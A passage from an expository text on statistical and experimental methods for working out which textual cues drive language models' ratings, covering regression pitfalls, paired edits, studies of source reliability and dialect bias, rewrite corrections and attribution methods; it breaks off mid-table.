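### Imperfect measures of the right cue

To measure socialising, an analyst might count words such as "party" and "friends". The count will miss "we didn't get home until four" and include "my friends are all useless". Suppose its reliability is .60, which means that 60 per cent of the variation in the count reflects real differences in how much people write about socialising. The count then correlates less strongly with both the ratings (.46) and the exclamation marks (.54), and the weight for exclamation marks becomes

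*b*(B) = (.42 − .46 × .54) / (1 − .54²) = .24

The regression now gives a substantial weight to exclamation marks, even though they have no influence on the judgement. This happens because they correlate with the socialising that the count misses. The false weight grows as the count becomes less accurate.

| Reliability of the socialising count | Weight of the count | Weight of exclamation marks |
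|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .60 | 0 |
| .80 | .45 | .14 |
| .60 | .34 | .24 |
| .40 | .24 | .31 |

The two weights are equal at a reliability of .49, where the count correlates with real socialising at .70, no better than the exclamation marks do. Hoffman's relative weights don't solve this problem, because at a reliability of .60 they still assign 39 per cent of the explained variation to the exclamation marks.

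Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, demonstrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and neither causes the other. Sales and deaths correlated at .49 over 120 simulated days. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of .40, left it at .33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, controlling for the ratings failed to remove the false relationship 92 per cent of the time.

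A larger sample makes this error more likely, because it makes the false weight more precise. In the socialising example, the weight of .24 has a standard error of about .05 with 400 users and .01 with 10,000. Language models can judge far more texts than people can, so studies of them are especially prone to this error.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which explicitly allow for measurement error. With text, it is hard to know how large that error is. A word-counting program gives the same count every time, so its retest reliability is perfect, but that reliability does not measure how well the count in this example matches the socialising that the model responds to.

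### Cues that nobody measured

If the analyst doesn't measure socialising, the exclamation marks keep their full weight of .42. A positive *C* in the lens model equation may indicate that a cue is missing, but only if that cue is related to the criterion.

Missing or badly defined cues can also make a cue's regression weight misleading when its correlation with the judgements is zero. Hoffman uses a statistics textbook example in which one cue correlates .40 with the judgements, a second correlates zero with them, and the two cues correlate .71 with each other. The regression weights are .80 for the first cue and −.57 for the second. Hoffman points out that the second cue would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it.

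Facebook updates could produce these numbers. Suppose the first cue is how often a user writes "party", which refers to a celebration half the time and to a political party the other half. The second cue is the number of other political words, such as "election", which for simplicity rises and falls exactly with the political uses of "party". The model ignores politics and gives higher extraversion ratings to people who write about celebrations. The regression gives the political words a negative weight because this subtracts the political uses of "party" from the count. An analyst could easily mistake that weight for evidence that the model rates political people as introverted.

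A different model could produce the same correlations by responding to the word "party" in every sense and lowering the rating for words like "election". Hoffman's relative weight for the political words is zero in both cases, which is correct only for the model that ignores politics. Adding a post about an election that did not contain the word "party" would lower the rating only from the model that penalises politics, but the data contain no such post.

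### Different weights, similar predictions

The estimated weights of overlapping cues are unstable even if the analyst has measured every relevant cue perfectly. Suppose that two cues correlate at .90 and each has a true weight of .30. With 200 texts, the standard error of each weight is about .13. The standard error of their sum is only about .06, because an overestimate of one weight usually comes with an underestimate of the other. The analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the two cues together predict the ratings, but she knows little about their separate weights.

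The problem is milder when cues overlap less, but it does not disappear. The sum *X* + 2*Y* weights *Y* twice as heavily as *X*, and 2*X* + *Y* does the reverse. The two sums still correlate at .80 when *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, and at .96 when *X* and *Y* correlate at .70. Suppose that, in the second case, a model's ratings depend on the two cues only through *X* + 2*Y*, which correlates with the ratings at .80. The reversed rule, 2*X* + *Y*, would correlate with the ratings at .77.

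The psychologist Robyn Dawes discovered the practical importance of this while studying why regressions fitted to judges' decisions often predict outcomes better than the judges do. He had assumed that such a regression extracts the valid principles from a judge's inconsistent behaviour. As Dawes (1972) reports in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he then asked a research assistant to try random weights instead. The assistant scaled each cue so that higher values predicted a higher outcome, then made 10,000 rules for each task, each with a random positive weight for every cue.

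Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published a fuller account in 1974. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarises their results for five tasks. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Regressions fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from test profiles | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
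| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

The random weights predicted outcomes about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights predicted them better. The same mathematics applies to predicting verdicts. If the cues are positively correlated or unrelated, many sets of weights with the right signs produce similar scores. Dawes concluded in 1972 that linear models are very useful for making decisions but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit too easily.

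The results depend on the weights having the right signs, so a regression is usually better evidence of a cue's direction than of its exact weight. They also depend on how the cues correlate. If *X* and *Y* correlated at −.50, the two sums above would correlate at only .50, and it would be much easier to tell from the ratings which sum was used. An analyst who collects existing texts cannot change how the cues correlate, but an experimenter can write texts in which they vary independently.

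More data make regression weights more stable, but Dawes suggests that it may take 15 or 20 cases per cue before these weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. With the 93 categories of the LIWC dictionary as cues, that would mean about 1,400 to 1,900 texts.

### Judges who do more than add

A regression can also fit well when the judge doesn't add up the cues at all. In the ellipse task, which came from a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, each ellipse had a size *i*, an eccentricity *j* and a greyness *k*, and its value was

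*ij* + *jk* + *ik*

This formula consists entirely of products, so the effect of size depends on the other two properties. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three properties had a correlation of .97 with the formula's values.

Dawes explains such results by noting that in many tasks, a higher value on a cue always points in the same direction, whatever the other cues are. A weighted sum is then usually a good approximation, and errors in measuring the cues make it a better one. Suppose that a judge gives a high rating only when two cues both exceed a cut-off. If the cues are measured perfectly and plotted against each other, the high ratings fill a rectangle with a sharp corner. Measurement error blurs the corner and makes the best dividing line closer to straight. A weighted sum gives a straight dividing line, so it fits this judge better when the cues are badly measured.

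Hoffman describes a counselling psychologist, D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. In an interview, D said that some of the scores mattered only in pairs, when both were extreme. Hoffman used this description to build a model that included products of paired scores and gave extra weight to extreme values. Its predictions correlated with D's ratings at .88, but an ordinary weighted sum reached .91. D may have been adding up the scores without realising it, or may have combined them as described in a way that a sum happened to approximate, and the two correlations cannot show which.

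Language often breaks the condition that makes sums work well, because context can reverse a word's meaning. "I love my job" might raise an agreeableness rating, while "I just love being ignored" might lower it. Suppose each sincere "love" raises the rating by .2 and each ironic one lowers it by .2. If 90 per cent of the uses are sincere, the average effect is .16. If half are ironic, the average is zero, and an analyst who counts the word could conclude that it has no effect, although it changed the rating every time. Word counts also miss negation, which has a similar effect. The analyst's cues may therefore be much cruder than the model's.

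Adding negated and ironic uses as separate cues would help if the analyst could identify them reliably. But context changes the meaning of a word in many other ways, and each new cue requires more texts.

### From one collection to another

The weights in a regression depend on the texts as well as on the judge. If exclamation marks correlated with socialising at .10 in job applications instead of .70, the correlation between exclamation marks and the ratings would fall from .42 to .06, even though the model's policy would be the same.

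Even when the model does use a cue, the cue's correlation with the ratings depends on how much the cue varies within the group. In the example, socialising correlates with the ratings at .60. In a group whose members varied only half as much in how often they wrote about socialising, the correlation would be about .35, although each additional post about it would still have the same effect on the rating. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range, and Kaufmann and colleagues include it among those that distort lens model estimates.

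The users in Peters and Matz's study were 24 years old on average, 63 per cent were women, and all had posted at least 200 updates. Cue weights from this group might not apply to older people or to those who rarely post. Predicting the ratings of a held-out fifth of the users would not reveal this, because those users come from the same group. Testing the regression on job applications or emails would be more informative. Failure there would show that the regression had relied on something particular to Facebook, though not which cue was the proxy.

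### From many texts to one verdict

Suppose a user writes about socialising 1.5 standard deviations more than average. With a weight of .60, the regression predicts a rating .90 standard deviations above average. But the cue leaves 64 per cent of the variation in ratings unexplained, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, about one in eight users with this much socialising in their updates will still get a below-average rating. The weight describes the whole group and cannot show what determined any one person's rating.

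How researchers combine ratings can widen this gap. Peters and Matz, for example, averaged each model's ratings over ten batches of updates. The exclamation marks in one batch could not affect the rating of another, because the model rated each batch separately. Yet an analyst who compares each user's total number of exclamation marks with their average rating treats all ten batches as one text. If sociable people use many exclamation marks in some batches and write about parties in others, the totals will correlate with the ratings even if the two cues never occur in the same batch.

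Comparing batches by the same user would give stronger evidence. If a user's batches with more exclamation marks get higher ratings than their other batches, stable differences between users cannot be the reason. However, the user may have posted excitedly during a week with many parties, so the exclamation marks could still be a proxy for something else in the batch.

### When a language model also rates the cues

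When the same language model rates both the cues and the users, a shared impression can create a sizeable correlation by itself. Suppose that the model's overall impression of a user correlates at .80 with its extraversion rating and at .70 with its rating of how warm the updates sound. If nothing else connects the two ratings, they will correlate at

.80 × .70 = .56

The warmth rating would look like an important cue, although warmth in the updates might have no effect on the extraversion rating. The warmth rating is a second judgement, not a feature of the text like exclamation marks, so we would also have to ask where it came from.

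If the model rates warmth and extraversion in one answer, the order matters as well. A warmth rating that comes first can influence the extraversion rating, so measuring the cue may change the judgement. If the extraversion rating comes first, it may affect the warmth rating, and the analyst no longer knows that the cue came before the verdict. Asking for the ratings in separate conversations prevents one from directly affecting the other, but the same overall impression can still shape both. Human coders who have not seen the model's ratings provide a more independent measure, but they cost more.

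### Hoffman's paramorphic representation

Hoffman calls a regression fitted to someone's judgements a paramorphic representation because it can predict the judgements without necessarily copying the process that produced them. The term comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures. Aragonite can turn into calcite over time, and mineralogists call the result a paramorph of aragonite. A chemist who knows only the formula can predict many properties of the substance but cannot tell which mineral it is. Similarly, the regression describes some properties of the judge and leaves others unknown.

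One of his examples uses two formulas:

judgement = *X* + *Y*

judgement = √(*X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*)

The expression under the root is (*X* + *Y*)², so the two formulas always give the same answer if the cues are positive. A judge might carry out either calculation, or neither. Hoffman concludes that even perfect prediction of the judgements would not reveal the mental process.

Hoffman also came close to perfect prediction in practice. One of his judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine scores, then did so again several days later. The two sets correlated at .88, which limits the correlation with any prediction to about .94. A regression's weighted sum of the scores reached .95, slightly above this limit, presumably because of sampling error. The regression predicted the judgements as well as the judge's own consistency allowed, but by Hoffman's argument it did not show how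 the judge had reached them.

In the 1979 article, Dawes takes Hoffman to mean that judges do not calculate a weighted average and that the regression only simulates what they do. This is stronger than Hoffman's own claim. Hoffman says that we do not know how accurately the regression represents the process, so some judges may in fact add up the cues.

An experiment on the text could decide between the two rules in the proxy example, but not between Hoffman's two formulas. The formulas agree for all positive values of *X* and *Y*, so they imply the same influence for each cue and differ only in the steps between cue and judgement. A rule based on socialising and a rule based on exclamation marks give similar predictions only in texts where socialising and exclamation marks occur together. The rules disagree about what would happen if someone removed the exclamation marks.

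### When prediction is enough

Hoffman did not consider this a serious weakness. He used "mental process" to mean a mathematical relationship that accounts for the regularities in someone's judgements, and he argued that a scientific model need not resemble what happens inside the judge. Much useful work needs only a model of this kind, which is the best reply to the objections above.

The reply is strongest for forecasting. A company that wants to know how a model will rate next month's applications can use any cue that predicts the ratings, even a proxy. The same is true when a regression replaces an inconsistent human judge, because nobody needs to know how the judge thought. Dawes describes a study in which 80 Illinois students predicted other students' grades. A regression fitted to each student's predictions was more accurate than the student.

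Forecasts of this kind depend on the texts staying much the same. If applicants hear that exclamation marks go with high extraversion ratings, they may use more of them. The marks will then no longer indicate how much applicants write about socialising, and the forecasts will fail if the marks were only a proxy for that.

Prediction is also enough for some audits, because an auditor can establish that a model gives one group lower ratings, or makes larger errors about it, without knowing which cues are responsible. For example, Peters and Matz found that GPT-3.5 made larger errors when estimating the openness and conscientiousness of older users than of younger ones, while GPT-4 did not.

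An auditor who asks whether the model treats equally qualified people differently has a harder task. Suppose that A in the earlier example is an applicant's real qualifications, as the text describes them, and B is group membership. If the auditor's measure of qualifications has a reliability of .60, a regression that controls for that measure will give group membership a weight of .24, even though the model responds only to qualifications. The difference between the groups' average ratings is real, but the regression wrongly attributes part of it to group membership.

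Different correlations can show that two judges respond differently, but equal correlations do not show that they use the same cues. Suppose that two language models rate the same 10,000 texts with equal reliability, and exclamation marks correlate at .42 with one model's ratings and .05 with the other's. Both correlations use the same texts and counts, so any proxies and measurement errors are the same for both. The models must therefore respond to the texts differently, whatever the reason. But if both correlations were .42, one model could still be responding to the exclamation marks and the other to the socialising that accompanies them.

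In 1970, the psychologist Robert Holt suggested that clinical judgement may be less about prediction than about understanding. Dawes replied that few would deny that understanding involves some ability to predict. Likewise, an explanation of a model's ratings that fails to predict them is probably wrong or incomplete. But predicting the ratings doesn't show that an explanation is right, since exclamation marks can predict ratings that they do not affect.

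The reply fails for anyone who wants to know what would happen if the text were different. An applicant who asks whether she would have got a higher rating without the exclamation marks is asking about the effect of those marks in her own text. She cannot learn that from a correlation across thousands of other people's texts, but she might learn it by resubmitting her application without the marks.

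## Changing the text to see whether the judgement changes

An applicant who wonders whether her exclamation marks affected her rating can delete them, submit the application again and compare the two ratings. Researchers call this a paired edit. The difference between the two ratings is the cue influence:

influence = judgement of the text with the cue − judgement of the text without it

A study repeats the edit on many texts and averages the differences in judgement. Each text is compared with its own edited version, so a proxy cue shows no influence even if nobody has measured the cue it accompanies.

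Comparing one rating of each version can still mislead if the model's ratings of the same text vary. If those ratings have a standard deviation of .5, the difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of about .71 even when the edit has no effect, so a change of a whole point could be chance. Averaging 50 ratings of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to .10.

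### Several cues at once

A paired edit measures the influence of a cue in texts where everything else stays as it was. The same cue might have a different influence in other texts. To find out, a researcher can use a factorial design, which includes every combination of two or more cues. With two cues, each text needs four versions. Suppose the average extraversion ratings are these:

| | No exclamation marks | Exclamation marks |
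|---|---|---|
| No party | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A party | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The main effect of a cue is its influence averaged over the levels of the other cue. It is 1.0 for parties (3.5 − 2.5) and 0.5 for exclamation marks (3.25 − 2.75). But exclamation marks raise the rating by 1.0 in posts about parties and by 0 in other posts. The interaction is the difference between these two influences, here 1.0.

In real updates, calm posts about parties might be too rare to reveal this. In a factorial design, the researcher writes equally many texts of each kind, so the cues are uncorrelated and their effects are easy to separate. But each additional cue doubles the number of versions. Five cues require 32 versions of every text, and ten require 1,024.

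### Exchanging the track records of two sources

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used both designs to study how 13 language models choose between conflicting reports in 500 fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a trusted record gives the location of a reference binder at 10:00, and two observers later disagree about whether it is in the upper or the lower cabinet. According to the text, one observer was right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight.

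The model has to choose the location that the evidence supports better. Zhang and colleagues then exchange the two track records, leave everything else as it was, and ask again in a new conversation. If A and B are the two locations, the effect of the swap is

Δ = Pr(B when B's source has the better record) − Pr(B when A's source has it)

where Pr is the share of scenarios in which the model chooses B. A model that always sides with the better source has an effect of 100 percentage points, and one that never changes its choice has an effect of 0.

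In further conversations, Zhang and colleagues asked which source had been right more often. Eight of the 13 models almost always answered correctly when the track records differed. The table shows, in percentage points, how these eight responded to the swap and to three other changes in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

| Model | Correctly names the better source (%) | Swapped track records | Independent records | Time of event | Order in the text |
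|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

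GPT-6 Sol changed its choice in every scenario and Qwen3.8-27B in none, although both could identify the better source. Failure to recognise the better source doesn't explain the small effects. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B correctly identified the better source both before and after the swap, the effect was still 0.7 points.

The models that ignored track records still used other evidence. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether two reports came from independent records or from the same one. Qwen3.5-27B was swayed by the order of the paragraphs, which should not matter. The negative sign means that it tended to choose the location whose report came last. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record of where the binder was at 14:00, the time in question, all eight models were right at least 96 per cent of the time.

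Zhang and colleagues treat no answer to the original question as correct. If the track records were the only evidence, and one source really was right seven-eighths of the time and the other only half, the odds would be 7 to 1 in favour of the better source. The scenarios also contain the initial record and other details, so a model that keeps its choice is not necessarily making a mistake, but a choice that depends on paragraph order is harder to defend.

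The percentages also measure only whether a model's choice changed, not how much its probabilities moved. The Qwen models always gave their most probable answer, so a drop in the probability of "upper cabinet" from .95 to .55 would count as no effect, while a drop from .51 to .49 would count as a complete reversal. The zero for Qwen3.8-27B therefore shows that track records never changed its choice, but they may have changed its probabilities. The Qwen models also answered without reasoning first, whereas the commercial systems ran in their providers' own settings, which may account for some of the gap between them.

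The weakest models often failed to give valid answers. Qwen3.5-2B gave too few for any estimate. Qwen3.5-4B had an apparent swap effect of 8.6 points, but only 139 of its 300 pairs were usable. The true figure could be anywhere from −42 to 49 points, depending on the results for the missing pairs.

### The same cue in different surroundings

The factorial part of the study crossed track record, quality of the evidence and independence, which gave eight versions of each scenario. For Claude Opus 4.7, the main effect of track record was 23.7 points, but its interaction with independence was −37.7. This implies that track record shifted the judgement by about 43 points when the reports came from one shared record and about 5 when they came from separate records. Perhaps independent reports were usually enough to decide the judgement, leaving track record little to change.

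GPT-6 Sol's results also show that one number cannot describe how much independent evidence affects a model's choices. In the factorial scenarios, independence changed its choices by only 0.7 points. It changed them by 42.3 points in a separate test, where Zhang and colleagues had two speakers deliver reports that came either from one record or from two.

Interactions are also easier to find by accident than main effects, because each is a difference between differences. A pilot study with 50 scenarios suggested a large interaction between quality and independence. Zhang and colleagues then tested six Qwen models on 300 scenarios and could not confirm the interaction in any of the five models that gave usable answers.

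The results were broadly similar with more natural wording. In 80 such scenarios, the swap effect was still 100 points for GPT-6 Sol and 0 for Qwen3.8-27B, while GPT-5.4's rose from 6.3 to 16.2. But Zhang and colleagues wrote these scenarios too, and real disputes are messier.

### Prompts that change a cue's influence

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a different prompt could make three Qwen models use the track records. They inserted extra material just before the question in all 500 scenarios. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of swapping the track records.

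| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts as a structured list | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The list and a rule for weighing evidence | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

For the two larger models, repeating facts that were already in the prompt made the track records matter. Setting the facts out as a list added little, but the rule had a large effect. The rule told the models to consider each source's reliability, so the increase partly measures how well they follow instructions. The smallest model still ignored track records when given the same rule. It did respond to another part of the rule, which said that repeated reports from one record are not independent. The influence of independent records on its choices rose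 from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

The irrelevant material also changed the influence of paragraph order, reducing it from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 26.7 to 11.7 in Qwen3.6-27B, but raising it from 16.7 to 34.9 in Qwen3.5-9B. Adding text can therefore change how a model uses a cue that the addition left unchanged. A study that compared the original prompt only with the restated facts would have attributed all of the change in the order effect to the facts. The version with irrelevant material shows how much of that change might have come from adding any text.

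### Dialect and what it brings with it

Swapping "seven of eight" and "four of eight" in the binder scenarios changes almost nothing else. A social cue is much harder to change by itself. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of texts in African American English and Standardized American English. In one pair, a writer who is happy to wake up from a bad dream says "I be so happy" in the first version and "I am so happy" in the second. The prompts asked what the writer was like and never mentioned race.

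The 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and are all now old, associated the African American English texts with worse traits. For three of the model families, the five most strongly associated adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the five adjectives that Americans most associated with African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models matched the writers of these texts with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder trials they chose the death penalty more often if the defendant's statement was in African American English. When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly, the models gave much more favourable descriptions, and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were entirely positive, so a test that only named racial groups would have missed the problem.

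The models' judgements are unlikely to reflect a general bias against unusual spelling or grammar. Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts containing random errors, and neither adequately explained the results. They also found that single features, such as "be" for habitual actions or "finna" for something about to happen, evoked the stereotypes by themselves, and that texts with more of these features evoked stronger ones.

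Only half of the experimental settings used paired edits, which were translations with the same meaning. The other half compared texts by different people on different topics. This second kind is more realistic, because dialect and topic go together, but it mixes their effects. Hofmann and colleagues report combined figures because the two kinds gave broadly similar results.

Later research has extended the question to newer models and other dialects, including German ones. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared dialect with other ways of signalling race. They sent LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. A typical prompt describes unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. They chose questions whose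 answers should not depend on the user's race or gender.

Tonneau and colleagues signalled to the model that a user was Black by giving the user a typical first name, stating the user's race, putting an earlier conversation by a Black user before the question, or translating the question into African American English. Studies of bias usually use only one such signal and assume that another would give the same result.

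Different kinds of signal for the same race often change a model's answers in different ways. Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much each signal changed the answer to every question, compared with no signal. These changes correlated at only about .66 when two different kinds of signal indicated the same race, but at about .98 when the same kind of signal indicated different races. So the kind of signal mattered more than the race it was meant to convey.

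Conclusions about bias also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one signal favoured Black users while another favoured White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Results for gender were equally inconsistent. But many of these differences are small. OLMo-2 reacted to dialect more strongly than the other models, and even its answers differed by no more than 8 per cent. With so many prompts, tiny differences are statistically clear, so opposite results from two signals need not mean serious discrimination in one case and serious favouritism in the other.

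### Reading level and inferred race

Tonneau and colleagues measured two things that might explain the inconsistency. The first was reading level, estimated from the length of sentences and words. Earlier conversations raised the reading level of the prompt and dialect lowered it. The kind of signal accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in reading level. A researcher who translates a question into African American English therefore also lowers its reading level, and a model might respond to either change.

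The second was whether the models detected the signal, so Tonneau and colleagues asked them to infer the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified 99 per cent of Black users when the prompt stated their race, but only about 10 per cent from dialect and fewer than 2 per cent from an earlier conversation. OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, although dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers. It must have reacted to the wording without identifying the group, or at least without reporting it when asked.

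A regression then related each model's answers to the intended race, the race the model inferred and the reading level. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and inferred race did so in seven. For example, GPT-5.2 suggested salaries about $1,240 higher when it inferred that a user was Black rather than White, and about $250 lower for each additional school grade of reading level. For LLaMA-3.1, the difference by inferred race was about $430. These figures are regression weights, so another difference between the signals, such as the topic of an earlier conversation, could account for part of them.

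When a model gives a worse answer to someone who writes in African American English, it may be responding to her grammar or to a race it has inferred. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, even if it may not matter to her. Removing names and photographs from applications would not change a response to grammar, and training the model to give the same answer whatever race a user states might not either.

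### Correcting the side effects of a rewrite

Editing thousands of texts by hand is impractical, so researchers usually have a language model rewrite them. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." The rewriting model, GPT-4o, often made other changes anyway, and almost always corrected typing errors.

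To measure the damage, Reber and colleagues used a cue that should have no influence at all, namely whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors to 30 per cent of the words in reviews that did begin with one. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to begin with the other kind of letter. A reward model, which is a model that scores other models' answers during training, scored every version. One review went as follows:

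| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typing errors are responsible. The solution proposed by Reber and colleagues is to have the model rewrite the text a second time, to restore the cue, and to compare the two rewrites:

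influence = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

Here, the result is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. For a review that originally lacks the cue, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the order of subtraction is reversed. Across the whole collection, the corrected estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the uncorrected estimate became steadily less accurate.

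The correction rests on two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes are the same whether the rewrite adds the cue or removes it. GPT-4o fixes typing errors whether it is adding a vowel or removing one, so the effect of those fixes cancels out. But if it makes an update gloomier when asked to make it sound less extraverted, it may make the update cheerful again when asked to restore the extraversion. The two rewrites would then also differ in cheerfulness, and a researcher would mistake the influence of cheerfulness for that of extraversion. The second assumption is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the score with or without the cue. If the reward model penalised typing errors more heavily in positive reviews, comparing two error-free rewrites would measure the influence of sentiment only in text without typing errors.

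Some unwanted changes affect the meaning. When GPT-4o had to make a review begin with a vowel, it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite began with "My ex-girlfriend". The mistake cancelled out because both rewrites contained it, but they still misdescribed the reviewer's relationship.

Adding a cue and removing it can also have effects of different sizes. Reber and colleagues therefore distinguish the cue's average influence among texts that already have it from its average influence among texts that lack it. An applicant deciding whether to remove exclamation marks needs the first average, while the second is for deciding whether to add them.

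The corrected method gave much smaller effects of length in leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined a reward model whose developers had tried to reduce several biases, including length bias. It had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and seemed to have begun penalising complexity.

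### From an average to a single verdict

A cue's average influence may not apply to a particular text, because opposite effects in different texts can cancel out. To explain the judgement of one text, a researcher has to edit that text and see whether the judgement changes.

The obvious way is to delete one word at a time and see how the verdict changes. Even a text of two words shows the difficulty. Suppose that a model rates how positive a text is, with 0 as neutral, and gives these ratings:

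| Text | Rating |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| good | 3 |
| not good | −2 |

Deleting "not" from "not good" changes the rating from −2 to 3, so the influence of "not" is −5. Deleting "good" changes it from −2 to −1, so the influence of "good" is −1. The two influences add up to −6, but the rating of "not good" is only 2 points below that of an empty text. The sum is wrong because each influence includes the whole interaction between the two words, so the interaction is counted twice.

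Deletion can also miss a cue's influence. Suppose an update mentions a party and a festival, and either is enough to raise the extraversion rating by a point. Deleting either one alone leaves the rating unchanged because the other remains, so neither appears to have any influence.

Shapley values avoid both problems. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its members. Applied to text, the method adds the words one at a time to an empty text, in every possible order, and gives each word its average contribution. For "not good", there are two orders:

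| Order | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −1 − 0 = −1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| "good" first | −2 − 3 = −5 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| Average | −3 | 1 |

The Shapley values, −3 and 1, add up to −2, as they should. In the other example, the party and the festival get half a point each.

The Shapley value of "good" is positive, yet deleting "good" would raise the rating from −2 to −1. The positive value comes from the order in which "good" is added first, which uses the rating of "good" alone, a text the author never wrote. Shapley values divide up the total fairly but do not predict what an edit would do. An applicant who wants a better rating needs to know how deleting the word would change it.

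They also require many ratings, because a text of *n* words has 2ⁿ possible selections of words. The Facebook updates that Peters and Matz used averaged 17 words, and an update of that length has 131,072 possible versions. Treating each update as a unit doesn't help much, since a batch of twenty has more than a million selections. In practice, software uses a random sample of orders and gets approximate values.

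### Gradient methods

Someone who has a model's weights can avoid most of these requests by calculating gradients. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4 because they do not have its weights. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and a gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of those numbers changes very slightly. Software can calculate the gradients for all the words at once by working backwards through the model's layers.

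The example of "not good" can be turned into a formula. Let *n* and *g* be the amounts of "not" and "good" in the text, from 0 for absent to 1 for present. The formula

rating = −*n* + 3*g* − 4*ng*

gives all four ratings in the table. The gradient for "not" is −1 − 4*g*, and the gradient for "good" is 3 − 4*n*. For the full text, where both amounts are 1, these are −5 and −1, the same as the results of deletion. They have the same fault, since they add up to −6.

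A method called integrated gradients calculates the gradients at many points between an empty text and the real one, and averages them. If the amounts of "not" and "good" rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for "not" goes from −1 to −5 and averages −3, while the gradient for "good" goes from 3 to −1 and averages 1. These averages are the Shapley values, calculated here without going through every possible order of adding the words.

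The match is exact only because the formula is simple. For real models, as Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez (2025) explain in *Text speaks louder*, integrated gradients approximate the Aumann–Shapley values, a version of Shapley's idea for quantities that vary continuously. Integrated gradients also depend on what happens halfway along the path, where the input contains half a "not" and half a "good". No text corresponds to that input, and nothing like it appeared in the model's training data.

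### Classifiers that found the answer in the text

Saeteros and colleagues used integrated gradients to study classifiers that infer personality from text. They made the classifiers by further training BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models, on two collections of text. One contained 2,479 student essays with Big Five scores. The other contained posts by about 8,600 members of an internet forum about the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types with codes such as INFP, where the I stands for introversion. Many psychologists consider the questionnaire unsound.

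The forum classifiers were right roughly 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 to 64 per cent for the essay classifiers, but this may be partly because forum members often discuss their own type. The words that best distinguished introverts from extraverts were codes such as INFP and ENFP. Saeteros and colleagues therefore replaced all type codes and similar terms, 1.6 per cent of the words, with a placeholder. In a third version of the text, they replaced the same number of words at random. The table shows how often the classifiers, given one person from each side of a dimension, could tell which was which. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

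| Dimension | Original posts | Type codes replaced | Random words replaced |
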